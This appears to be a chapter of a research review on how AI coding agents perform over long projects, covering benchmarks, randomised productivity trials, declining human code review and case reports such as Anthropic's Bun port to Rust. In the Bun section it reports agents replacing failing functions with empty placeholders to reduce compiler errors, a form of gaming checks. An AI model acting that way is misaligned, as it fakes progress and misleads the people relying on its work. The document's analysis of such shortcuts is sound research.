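Most coding benchmarks give an agent only one task, so they cannot show whether its work makes the next change harder. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 longer tasks built from the histories of real projects. In each task, two agents start with an old version of a program and try to give it the abilities of a later version, which is on average 233 days and 71 changes newer. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and the other changes the code to meet them.

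The main difficulty was regressions, meaning changes that break something that used to work. Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without causing one. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, got through more than half. Human programmers also break things during a long job, so these figures are not evidence that agents are worse than people. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company.

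The agents in SWE-CI began with code that people had written, while those in Orlanski, Roy and colleagues' *SlopCodeBench* (2026) started from nothing and then had to build on their own earlier code. One of its 36 problems asks for a program that searches code. In the first round the program only has to handle Python, but later rounds add five more languages and new kinds of search. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every part of the program will have to rewrite much of it.

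The problems have three to eight rounds each, 196 in total. GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, but it passed every test in only 14.8 per cent of rounds, and no model got through a whole problem. The standard is strict because each round repeats all the earlier tests, so one early mistake can make every later round fail. Counting only the tests of each round's central features, GPT-5.5 passed 66.8 per cent.

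Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code changed. Their main measure, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most tangled functions. Erosion rose in 77 per cent of the agents' runs. Over eight rounds, one function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240, as the agent kept adding special cases instead of reorganising it. XCON grew in a similar way before its rewrites.

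The team compared this with the histories of 473 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Erosion rose in 53 per cent of those projects, and their code was on average half as eroded as the agents'. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because they added a whole feature in each round, while a change to a human project may be a few lines. The team had also told the agents only to solve the problem. When told to avoid bloated code, the agents began with much cleaner programs, but the code usually still deteriorated from round to round, and the agents passed slightly fewer rounds.

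Success fell in later rounds, and the cost per round more than doubled. The messier code may explain some of this, but later rounds also require more, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. The newest models tested also predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

These experiments are very short compared with the life of an expert system. GPT-5.5 took about six minutes per round, so it would finish an eight-round problem in under an hour. SWE-CI covers months of a project's history, but the agents work through it in at most 20 rounds. XCON had been in use for seven years when DEC's engineers were struggling to change it, and Gill's survey covered systems that were often five or more years old. The agent experiments also included no staff departures or changes in company priorities.

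Instruction files have not been in ordinary use long enough to fill the gap. According to Gloaguen and colleagues, the standard format dates from August 2025, so the oldest files in it are about 16 months old. If the systems in Gill's survey disappeared at a steady rate, about three quarters would still have been thriving after 16 months.

### When the supplier replaces the model

A company that owned an expert system could decide when to change the inference engine. Most companies that use agents rent the model, and its supplier eventually withdraws it. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), which describes how one business handles these withdrawals, reports that they happen roughly every 12 months and affect every product built on the model. The agent's instructions also need work when the model changes, because wording that suits one model may not suit the next.

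*When the Model Retires* (2026) examined what went wrong when open-source applications switched models. Where programmers made the change after the old model had shut down, reviewers found breakage in 63 per cent of changes involving Anthropic's models, 29 per cent for Google's and 19 per cent for OpenAI's. The ranking matched how much notice each company had given. Many of the faults were simple, such as an application requesting a model that no longer existed or using a setting that only the old model accepted.

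In 14 of 180 cases, or 8 per cent, the application failed without any visible error. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. In another, the AI analysis failed for weeks before anybody noticed. The true share may be higher, because the study could only include failures that a programmer eventually found and fixed.

These are mostly faults in the harness, and any software that depends on an outside service can have them. It is harder to tell whether a new model will make good use of notes accumulated under the old one. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends testing the new model on the existing notes before switching, and keeping the original records so the notes can be rebuilt if something is missing. DEC faced a similar problem whenever it rewrote XCON, but it could choose when to do the rewrite.

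## Field studies of agents at work

Field studies examine people who use AI for work they had to do anyway, whereas benchmarks use prepared tasks and the experiments on upkeep packed months of changes into a few hours. Most of the careful field studies concern programmers, because every change to a program leaves a dated record.

### METR's randomised trials

A randomised trial gives the strongest evidence that a tool caused a result, because researchers decide at random when people may use it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years.

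Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed for each task. Because the programmers had defined the tasks beforehand, they could not save the easy ones for AI.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and they took 19 per cent longer than when it was not (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

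The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. If a task took 100 minutes without AI, it would have taken 119 with AI, but they would have thought it took 80. Yet they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was mainly about AI. A user's sincere report that an agent saves time is therefore weak evidence that it does.

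Screen recordings showed that programmers using AI spent less of their time writing code and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. Some said the AI did not use the unwritten knowledge of the project that they had gained over years of working on it. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well speed up people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

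Earlier randomised experiments had found a gain. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) combined three company experiments covering 4,867 programmers. Those who received a tool that suggests code as they type completed 26 per cent more tasks (confidence interval about 6 to 46 per cent). But the number of completed tasks can also rise if people split their work into smaller pieces, which METR's design prevented.

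METR's first trial is now out of date as a measure of how much AI helps. METR began a second one in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten programmers who had also been in the first trial needed an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The 47 new participants needed an estimated 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

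The true saving was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, the kind that would have shown the largest savings. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated a speed-up of about 20 per cent under assumptions that deliberately favoured AI.

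METR has tried other methods, but they have their own weaknesses. In February 2026, METR had an AI model read 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of its staff and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, but they covered only tasks that the staff had chosen to give an agent. In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked people how much AI had raised the value of their work. Their average estimate was 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the gap in the first trial.

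### A model withdrawn for 19 days

An outside event can sometimes partly substitute for random assignment. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive cut off all access to it until 1 July. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 programmers who lost the model with 8,908 who used the older Claude Opus 4.8 and never used Fable 5. Most of the 297 switched to Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 percentage points lower than Fable 5 on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro.

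Hua counted pull requests (proposed changes to a program) and checked whether projects merged, or accepted, each one within seven days. The share merged was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available than during the suspension, with an interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. Hua also found no significant rise after five ordinary model upgrades.

However, the share had little room to rise, because the programmers already got more than 90 per cent of their changes merged. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the programmer who wrote the change had also merged it in 95 per cent of cases, and the typical wait was under half an hour. The measure therefore mostly shows whether programmers considered their own work finished. The number of changes merged per week has no such upper limit. It rose by 2.4 per cent after upgrades, with an interval from a 4.9 per cent fall to a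 10.2 per cent rise, so Hua's data do not rule out a modest gain.

Hua suspects that people mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. If so, a company that buys a better model may see little change until it gives the model harder work.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 programmers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged changes per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. By April 2026 the average programmer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

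Nobody assigned the tools at random, so He and colleagues compared the change in each programmer's output after adopting AI with the change in coworkers' output over the same months. They estimated that AI raised output about 1.5-fold. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once, and they could not tell from the data how much of it came from AI. Output rose about threefold among heavy users and not at all among light users, although productive people may simply use AI more.

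The programmers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller changes, because the typical change grew from 35 lines to 61. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the rise was 12 per cent and not statistically significant, which fits the slowdown METR found in mature projects.

Code review changed even more than output did:

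| Share of changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the growth in changes that no person reviewed, because the company's total number of changes had more than tripled. If the 89 per cent figure applied in early 2025, the number of such changes rose about ninefold.

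The share of changes that programmers later undid did not rise, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But programmers undo a change only after someone notices a serious fault, and He and colleagues had no data on defects, service failures or how hard the new code will be to maintain.

### From code to finished products

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub through the stages from writing code to releasing software. They studied tools that complete code as a programmer types, agents that work alongside a programmer and agents that work alone. They matched each programmer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, because a match from the same year might have been using AI without leaving a trace.

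| Stage | Output after adopting the tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent, but only the commit figure includes agents that work alone. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for those agents because they cannot release software directly. Without them, commits rose by 140 per cent, still far more than releases.

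People may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to two non-AI tools, and found very small effects. Their figure for releases is less certain, because it covers only the minority of programmers who had released something in the weeks before adoption.

They also examined four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps had grown overall, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release had not increased in any of the four. The new apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet.

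### How human review absorbs the gain

Suppose a team spends six hours writing each change and four hours reviewing, testing and releasing it. An agent cuts the writing to one hour, making that stage six times faster. Each change now takes five hours instead of ten, so the team's output only doubles. Even if the agent wrote code instantly, the other four hours would limit the gain to two and a half times.

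This assumes that the writers can help review. If only one specialist may approve changes and can check ten a week, the team will release ten a week however fast the agent writes, and the rest will wait.

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far AI's output can replace the human work that follows it. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code is worthless without extra human work. They estimated 0.25, so writing code faster adds little unless the later stages speed up too.

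A company can shorten its code review queue by hiring reviewers, using AI to review, or checking less. The company that He and colleagues studied had 1.5 times as many reviewers for 3.1 times as many changes, so it relied mostly on AI review. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that growing numbers of changes are pushing other teams toward AI review too.

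Human review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Their staff reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36 per cent as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that people closed most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects without any explicit review.

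Productivity figures can therefore improve because people are checking less. McCarthy relied on the physician to catch MYCIN's mistakes, and a company that relies on reviewers in the same way needs to know how many changes they read.

### How companies run agents

Most evidence from outside programming comes from surveys. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agents in regular use or pilot projects, in fields such as banking and healthcare. They also interviewed 20 teams.

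Most of the agents had little freedom. Of the 60 whose builders answered the question, 68 per cent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the team had set the order of the work in advance. One agent, which helped clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment, always looked up the patient's coverage, reviewed the medical need and then identified risks. Another wrote fault reports for engineers but could not alter the running system.

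People also did most of the checking. Of 31 builders who described their methods, 74 per cent relied on human checks and 52 per cent used a language model as a judge, often together with people. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark for their agent and relied on users' comments and on comparing versions in live use. The insurance agent's mistakes might become apparent only when a patient's approval was delayed or somebody lost money.

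Builders most often named technical performance, including reliability, as their main difficulty. Some teams kept old models running because a newer one broke their agent. These answers are consistent with the experiments on repeated runs and model changes. They also suggest that companies got useful work from unreliable agents by keeping tasks short and having people approve the results.

The builders' claims of success warrant more caution. Eighty per cent said they had built their agent to raise productivity, but only 39 per cent had compared it with existing software or with people doing the work. METR's first trial shows that people can be badly wrong about how much time they have saved.

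Pan and colleagues recruited largely through professional networks and events for people who build agents, and they deliberately studied systems that had reached users. Their percentages therefore don't represent typical attempts to build an agent. The percentages may also be out of date, because the study finished in November 2025 and newer models can work alone for much longer.

### Why organisations drop AI projects

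A survey of working agents cannot show why other projects ended. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) looked for abandoned AI systems of all kinds, not only agents, and got very different answers from two sources.

The first was a public database of AI incidents, which yielded 91 abandoned systems. Organisations had dropped 85 per cent of these after deployment. Ethical concerns, such as discrimination or surveillance, contributed to 81 of the 91 abandonments. This is unsurprising, because a system usually gets into such a database by causing a public controversy.

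The second source was a survey of people who work on AI systems. They described 12 abandoned projects and five more that they thought their organisations should have abandoned. Problems during development, such as unsuitable data or poor performance, contributed to 14 of these 17 cases. Organisational problems and lack of resources each contributed to nine, and ethical concerns to three. Only one of the 12 abandoned projects, a chatbot for people applying for public assistance, ended at the deployment stage.

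The survey is far too small to show how common each reason is, but it reveals failures that never become public. Some teams had trouble getting correct answers to test against. Others found it cheaper or easier to buy a system than to build one. Dropping a project in that case may be sensible, and it is weak evidence about whether the technology works.

Gill's survey of expert systems also found that organisational problems ended many projects, but those systems had already reached users. Most of the cases in Chappidi and Singh's survey had not, so the reasons found in the two surveys are not directly comparable.

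### A study of how long agents last

No study has yet followed up on AI agents as Gill did on the first commercial expert systems. In a 28-month study of one company, He et al. measured programmers' output, not whether particular agents stayed in use. Pan et al. surveyed each agent only once, and the Remote Labor Index does not measure continued use.

A better study would register a group of agents before anyone knew which would succeed, including pilots that might never reach users. Every year, researchers would record whether each agent was still in use, what it was allowed to do without approval, and how many hours people spent checking and correcting it. They would also need a comparison group of ordinary software projects started at the same time.

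The results could be compared with Gill's figures. If agents disappeared as fast as the early expert systems did, about 69 of the 86 in Pan and colleagues' survey would remain after one year and about 28 after five. Researchers would have to decide what counts as the same agent, since a company might replace an agent's model several times in five years.

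## Case reports of public agent demonstrations

Although nobody has yet followed a large group of agents for years, several companies have published detailed accounts of single projects in which agents wrote very large programs. Most come from people who ran the project or worked for the company behind it, like most of the evidence on XCON. Seven questions help to work out how much such an account proves:

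- Who chose the task?
- What tests or working program already existed?
- How much did people help?
- How many attempts did it take?
- What did it cost?
- Did outsiders get the same result?
- What happened to the product afterwards?

The launch of Devin, an early coding agent, shows why the choice of task matters. In March 2024 its maker, Cognition, published a video of Devin doing a job from the freelancing site Upwork. The programmer Carl Brown examined the video and found that Devin had not delivered what the client asked for, and that some of the errors it fixed were in code it had written. *Design a Coding Agent (Claude Code / GitHub Copilot / Cursor)* (2026) gives Cognition's published score on the SWE-bench benchmark as 13.86 per cent. In January 2025 three researchers at Answer.AI reported trying Devin on 20 tasks of their own. It succeeded at 3, failed at 14 and gave unclear results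 on 3. With so few tasks, the 15 per cent success rate could easily be luck, but the benchmark score was clearly a better guide to it than the video.

Agents have improved enormously since then. Four projects from 2026 were far larger than anything Devin attempted:

| Project | Code written | Time | Cost of the AI | What the agents' work could be checked against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser (Cursor) | over 1 million lines | about a week | trillions of tokens | Web standards and sample images |
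| C compiler (Anthropic) | 100,000 lines | two weeks | just under $20,000 | Compiler tests and an established compiler |
| Port of Bun (Anthropic) | about 1 million lines | 11 days | about $165,000 | The old program and its tests |
| Copilot agent runtime (GitHub) | over 800,000 lines | about three and a half months | about $120,000 | The old program |

### Translating Bun in 11 days

Bun is a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust.

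Sumner, who created Bun, chose the task to solve a real problem. Zig programmers have to specify when a program releases memory, and mistakes had caused a steady stream of leaks and crashes in Bun. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes. But the port also advertised a product of Sumner's employer. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an unreleased version of its Claude Fable 5 model.

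The agents started with a complete working program and a test suite of over a million checks. The tests were in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so they worked equally well on the Zig and Rust versions.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other agents listed how long each piece of data needed to stay in memory. After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, Sumner ran up to 64 agents at once. One agent translated a file, two others looked for reasons the translation was wrong, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers did not see the first agent's reasoning, so they were less likely to repeat its mistakes.

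None of the translated code worked at first. The agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. Once the full tests were running on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. On 14 May 2026, every test passed on all six versions of Bun, which are built for different operating systems and processors. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and he checked that they were running.

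Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days and usually corrected their instructions instead of their code. Early on, agents undid one another's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when he asked them to make the code compile, they replaced functions with errors with empty placeholders, which would have reduced the number of errors but also what the program could do. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

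He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the work by hand. The $165,000 is what the AI cost up to the day he merged the code, and excludes his own time and all later repairs.

Sumner had not expected the experiment to succeed, and days before the merge he still saw "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out" (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI*). If he had thrown it out, the public would probably have heard much less about the experiment.

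### Bun after the port

The port became a working product. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on it since 17 June. Willison (2026) checked this by searching his installed copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust files in it.

The best outside test came from Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun. Prisma had found that the old version leaked memory when a program repeatedly read the same stored file. The old version was using more than 900 megabytes after about 96 reads, while the Rust version peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 reads. The old version also stopped answering database queries after Prisma paused and restarted a machine, whereas the Rust version recovered. Prisma launched its service on the Rust version but claimed only that these particular failures had gone away.

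By 8 July, Sumner had counted 128 old bugs that the new version fixed and 19 known regressions, all since repaired. Most of the regressions came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For instance, one line checked a condition and also added a file to a list. Zig ran that line in every build, but Rust left it out of the build that users receive, so the file was never added there, although the developers' own build worked. Another regression came from a temporary number that an agent had left in place. It cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the lower limit.

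The 19 regressions are only those that people had found in eight weeks, when most users were presumably still on the old stable version. Some faults did not show up in ordinary tests. *2026 W20* (2026), a log of changes to Bun, reports that in the week of the merge the team began using Miri, a tool that detects unsafe uses of memory, and fixed a serious fault in a part of the program that stores data. About 4 per cent of the Rust code was still in sections where the compiler cannot fully check memory use.

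In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, raised the most important objection. He asked why the Zig version had contained so many bugs if the tests were good enough to justify merging a million unreviewed lines. Sumner did read much of the new code himself, but Kelley is right about the tests. The Zig version had passed them too, so they could show that the two versions behaved alike in the situations tested, but not that either was free of bugs. Kelley also argued that Bun could have achieved some of the improvements in speed and size without leaving Zig. He has an obvious interest in defending Zig, but he also admitted that he had not thought the technology could produce such a port.

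Bun released the first stable Rust version, Bun 1.4, on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. The "eleven days" is the time it took to pass the tests. Getting from the first translated file to a stable release took about three and a half months, during which the team also added many features. An update two weeks later, Bun 1.4.1, fixed 202 issues. That total doesn't measure the quality of the port, because it includes old bugs, new bugs and requests for improvements.

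There is less evidence about maintenance. The team asked for a close translation so that anyone who knew the Zig code could follow the Rust code, and Prisma's engineers found the new version easier to contribute to. But the new version has been in stable release for less than four months, which is too short to reveal the kind of slow decline XCON suffered.

GitHub's rebuild of the software that runs its Copilot agent was a similar task. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The $120,000 covers only the AI, so the total cost, including salaries, must have been considerably higher. Failures per task under the old and new software would be better evidence of quality than the number of lines. GitHub could measure this, since its *How we make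 AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* describes controlled experiments that the company runs with users before releasing other changes to Copilot.

### A compiler that could build Linux

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 16 agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns code written in the C programming language into instructions a computer can run. Carlini chose the task to find the limits of Claude Opus 4.6, and had given earlier models the same task. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Publishing these failures makes the success more informative because it shows how recently the task was out of reach.

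The agents had no internet access, but they had excellent ways to check their work. They used existing compiler test suites, and when all 16 got stuck on the same faults while compiling Linux, Carlini gave them GCC, a mature compiler written by people, as a reference. The test software compiled most of Linux's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting system worked, the selected files were probably fine. If it failed, the software switched some of those files back to GCC to narrow down the fault. Each agent could then work on a different file.

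Carlini wrote that most of his effort went into this environment of tests and feedback. Near the end, agents often broke old features when they added new ones, so he built stricter automatic checks to prevent this. His work justifies the "almost" in the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026).

The compiler built working versions of Linux for three kinds of processor, but for one of them it used GCC for part of the start-up code. Its own assembler and linker, which turn compiler output into a runnable program, were still faulty, so Carlini used GCC's in the demonstration video. He reported all of this in the announcement.

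Independent tests confirmed both the achievement and the faults. *CCC vs GCC* (2026) found that the new compiler processed every C file in Linux, but its output failed at the linking stage. It also compiled the database program SQLite correctly, but the result ran at least 737 times slower than GCC's version. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical article with real measurements, found that performance on eight standard test programs was on average more than 70 per cent lower than with GCC, so they took over three times as long. One of them repeatedly crashed on an Arm processor. The compiler also accepted faulty code that GCC rejects. In Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, a smaller program gave correct results and ran only 2.76 times slower than GCC's optimised version.

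The slowdown therefore ranged from less than threefold to several hundredfold or more, depending on the program. A demonstration with only the smallest program would have made the compiler look nearly ready for use. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Carlini never presented the compiler as a replacement for GCC, and reported that attempts to remove the new compiler's remaining limits often broke something else.

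### A browser that would not compile

In January 2026, the company Cursor announced that agents had built a web browser from scratch. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor's researchers had asked whether AI could keep a large project going for days and found the answer was "mostly yes".

Two days after the announcement, embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the published code did not compile. The writer went back through the last 100 commits and found none that compiled cleanly. Cursor had provided a video but no instructions for running the browser.

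Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the FastRender browser, explained in Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, why some commits did not compile. About 2,000 agents worked at once and made thousands of commits an hour. Requiring every commit to compile would have slowed them all down, so Lin allowed small errors that other agents soon fixed. At that speed, the agents made 100 commits in six minutes or less, and the 100 that were checked were a tiny part of a history of nearly 30,000. The check therefore shows that Cursor had published a version that outsiders could not use, but it doesn't prove that the browser had never worked.

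Cursor later added instructions, and Willison was able to try the browser. In a demonstration for him, it loaded Wikipedia and CNN slowly but usably. JavaScript was off because an agent had disabled that part, which was unfinished. Saying the browser was built "from scratch" was also an exaggeration, because the agents had used existing libraries for drawing graphics, shaping text and arranging parts of the page. Lin said he had never specified which parts the agents should write themselves.

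People gave no directions during a run, which could last a week. Lin had chosen a browser because building one is hard, the written standards are detailed, and anyone can see how well it works. The agents had copies of the standards and compared screenshots with sample images. Cursor built the browser to study how large groups of agents cooperate and never intended to release it as a product. The project produced useful evidence on that question, though Willison (2026) soon reported that one person with a single agent had built a smaller browser in three days.

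### What an existing program makes easier

If the boiler firm wants to translate its old repair program into a modern language, it can run 10,000 past calls through both versions and look for differences. The old program supplies the right answers, so nobody has to decide them, and the agents can repeat the comparison after every change. If the firm wants an agent to handle complaints that the old program never covered, a person has to judge each reply, and two experienced staff may disagree.

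Of the four projects, the two that replaced existing programs produced software for regular use. The compiler worked but was not good enough to replace GCC, and the browser was only a partial success. These results fit the idea that better checks lead to better results, but the evidence is weak because the projects also used different models and had different aims.

Tests can miss defects even when there is an old program to compare against. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026) examined small programs translated by C2SaferRust, a tool that keeps a rewrite only if it passes the tests its starting version passed. It compared four of these programs with the originals on 8,574 cases and found nine defects in three of them. One program, meant to show the last part of a file, showed a given number of lines when the user asked for that number of characters.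 Another lost 4,095 bytes of the file used in its acceptance test, and the test did not detect the loss because it never examined the output.

The researchers also planted 1,892 bugs to test their own comparison. It caught only 20 per cent, and many of the others were in code that none of their inputs ran. Bun's test suite was much larger, but it also could not catch faults in behaviour it never tested.

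The Bun port is good evidence that similar translations are feasible. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, adds that a company attempting one needs a motivated engineer who knows the program very well, extremely thorough tests, and a willingness to spend money before knowing the result. More generally, agents can work on a large project for days, separate reviewers catch some of their mistakes, and someone has to watch for shortcuts. But the port provides little evidence about how often an agent will be right when no one can reliably check its answer.

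### Why successes cannot give a failure rate

Companies can choose which projects to announce. Suppose they publish half of their successes and one in a hundred of their failures. If agents succeed at 20 per cent of 1,000 large projects, readers will see 100 successes and 8 failures, for an apparent success rate of 93 per cent. If agents succeed at 80 per cent, readers will see 400 successes and 2 failures, for an apparent rate of 99.5 per cent. In both cases, a reader of five reports will probably see five successes.

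More success stories would not solve this, because they would be selected in the same way. A single success can still show that a task is possible and roughly what it cost that time. Microsoft began using GitHub's coding agent on .NET, its large and heavily scrutinised programming platform, in May 2025. Its report on ten months of that work came closer to a count that includes failures. A buyer can ask a vendor for a simpler record, listing every project of this kind the vendor has started and the outcome of each.
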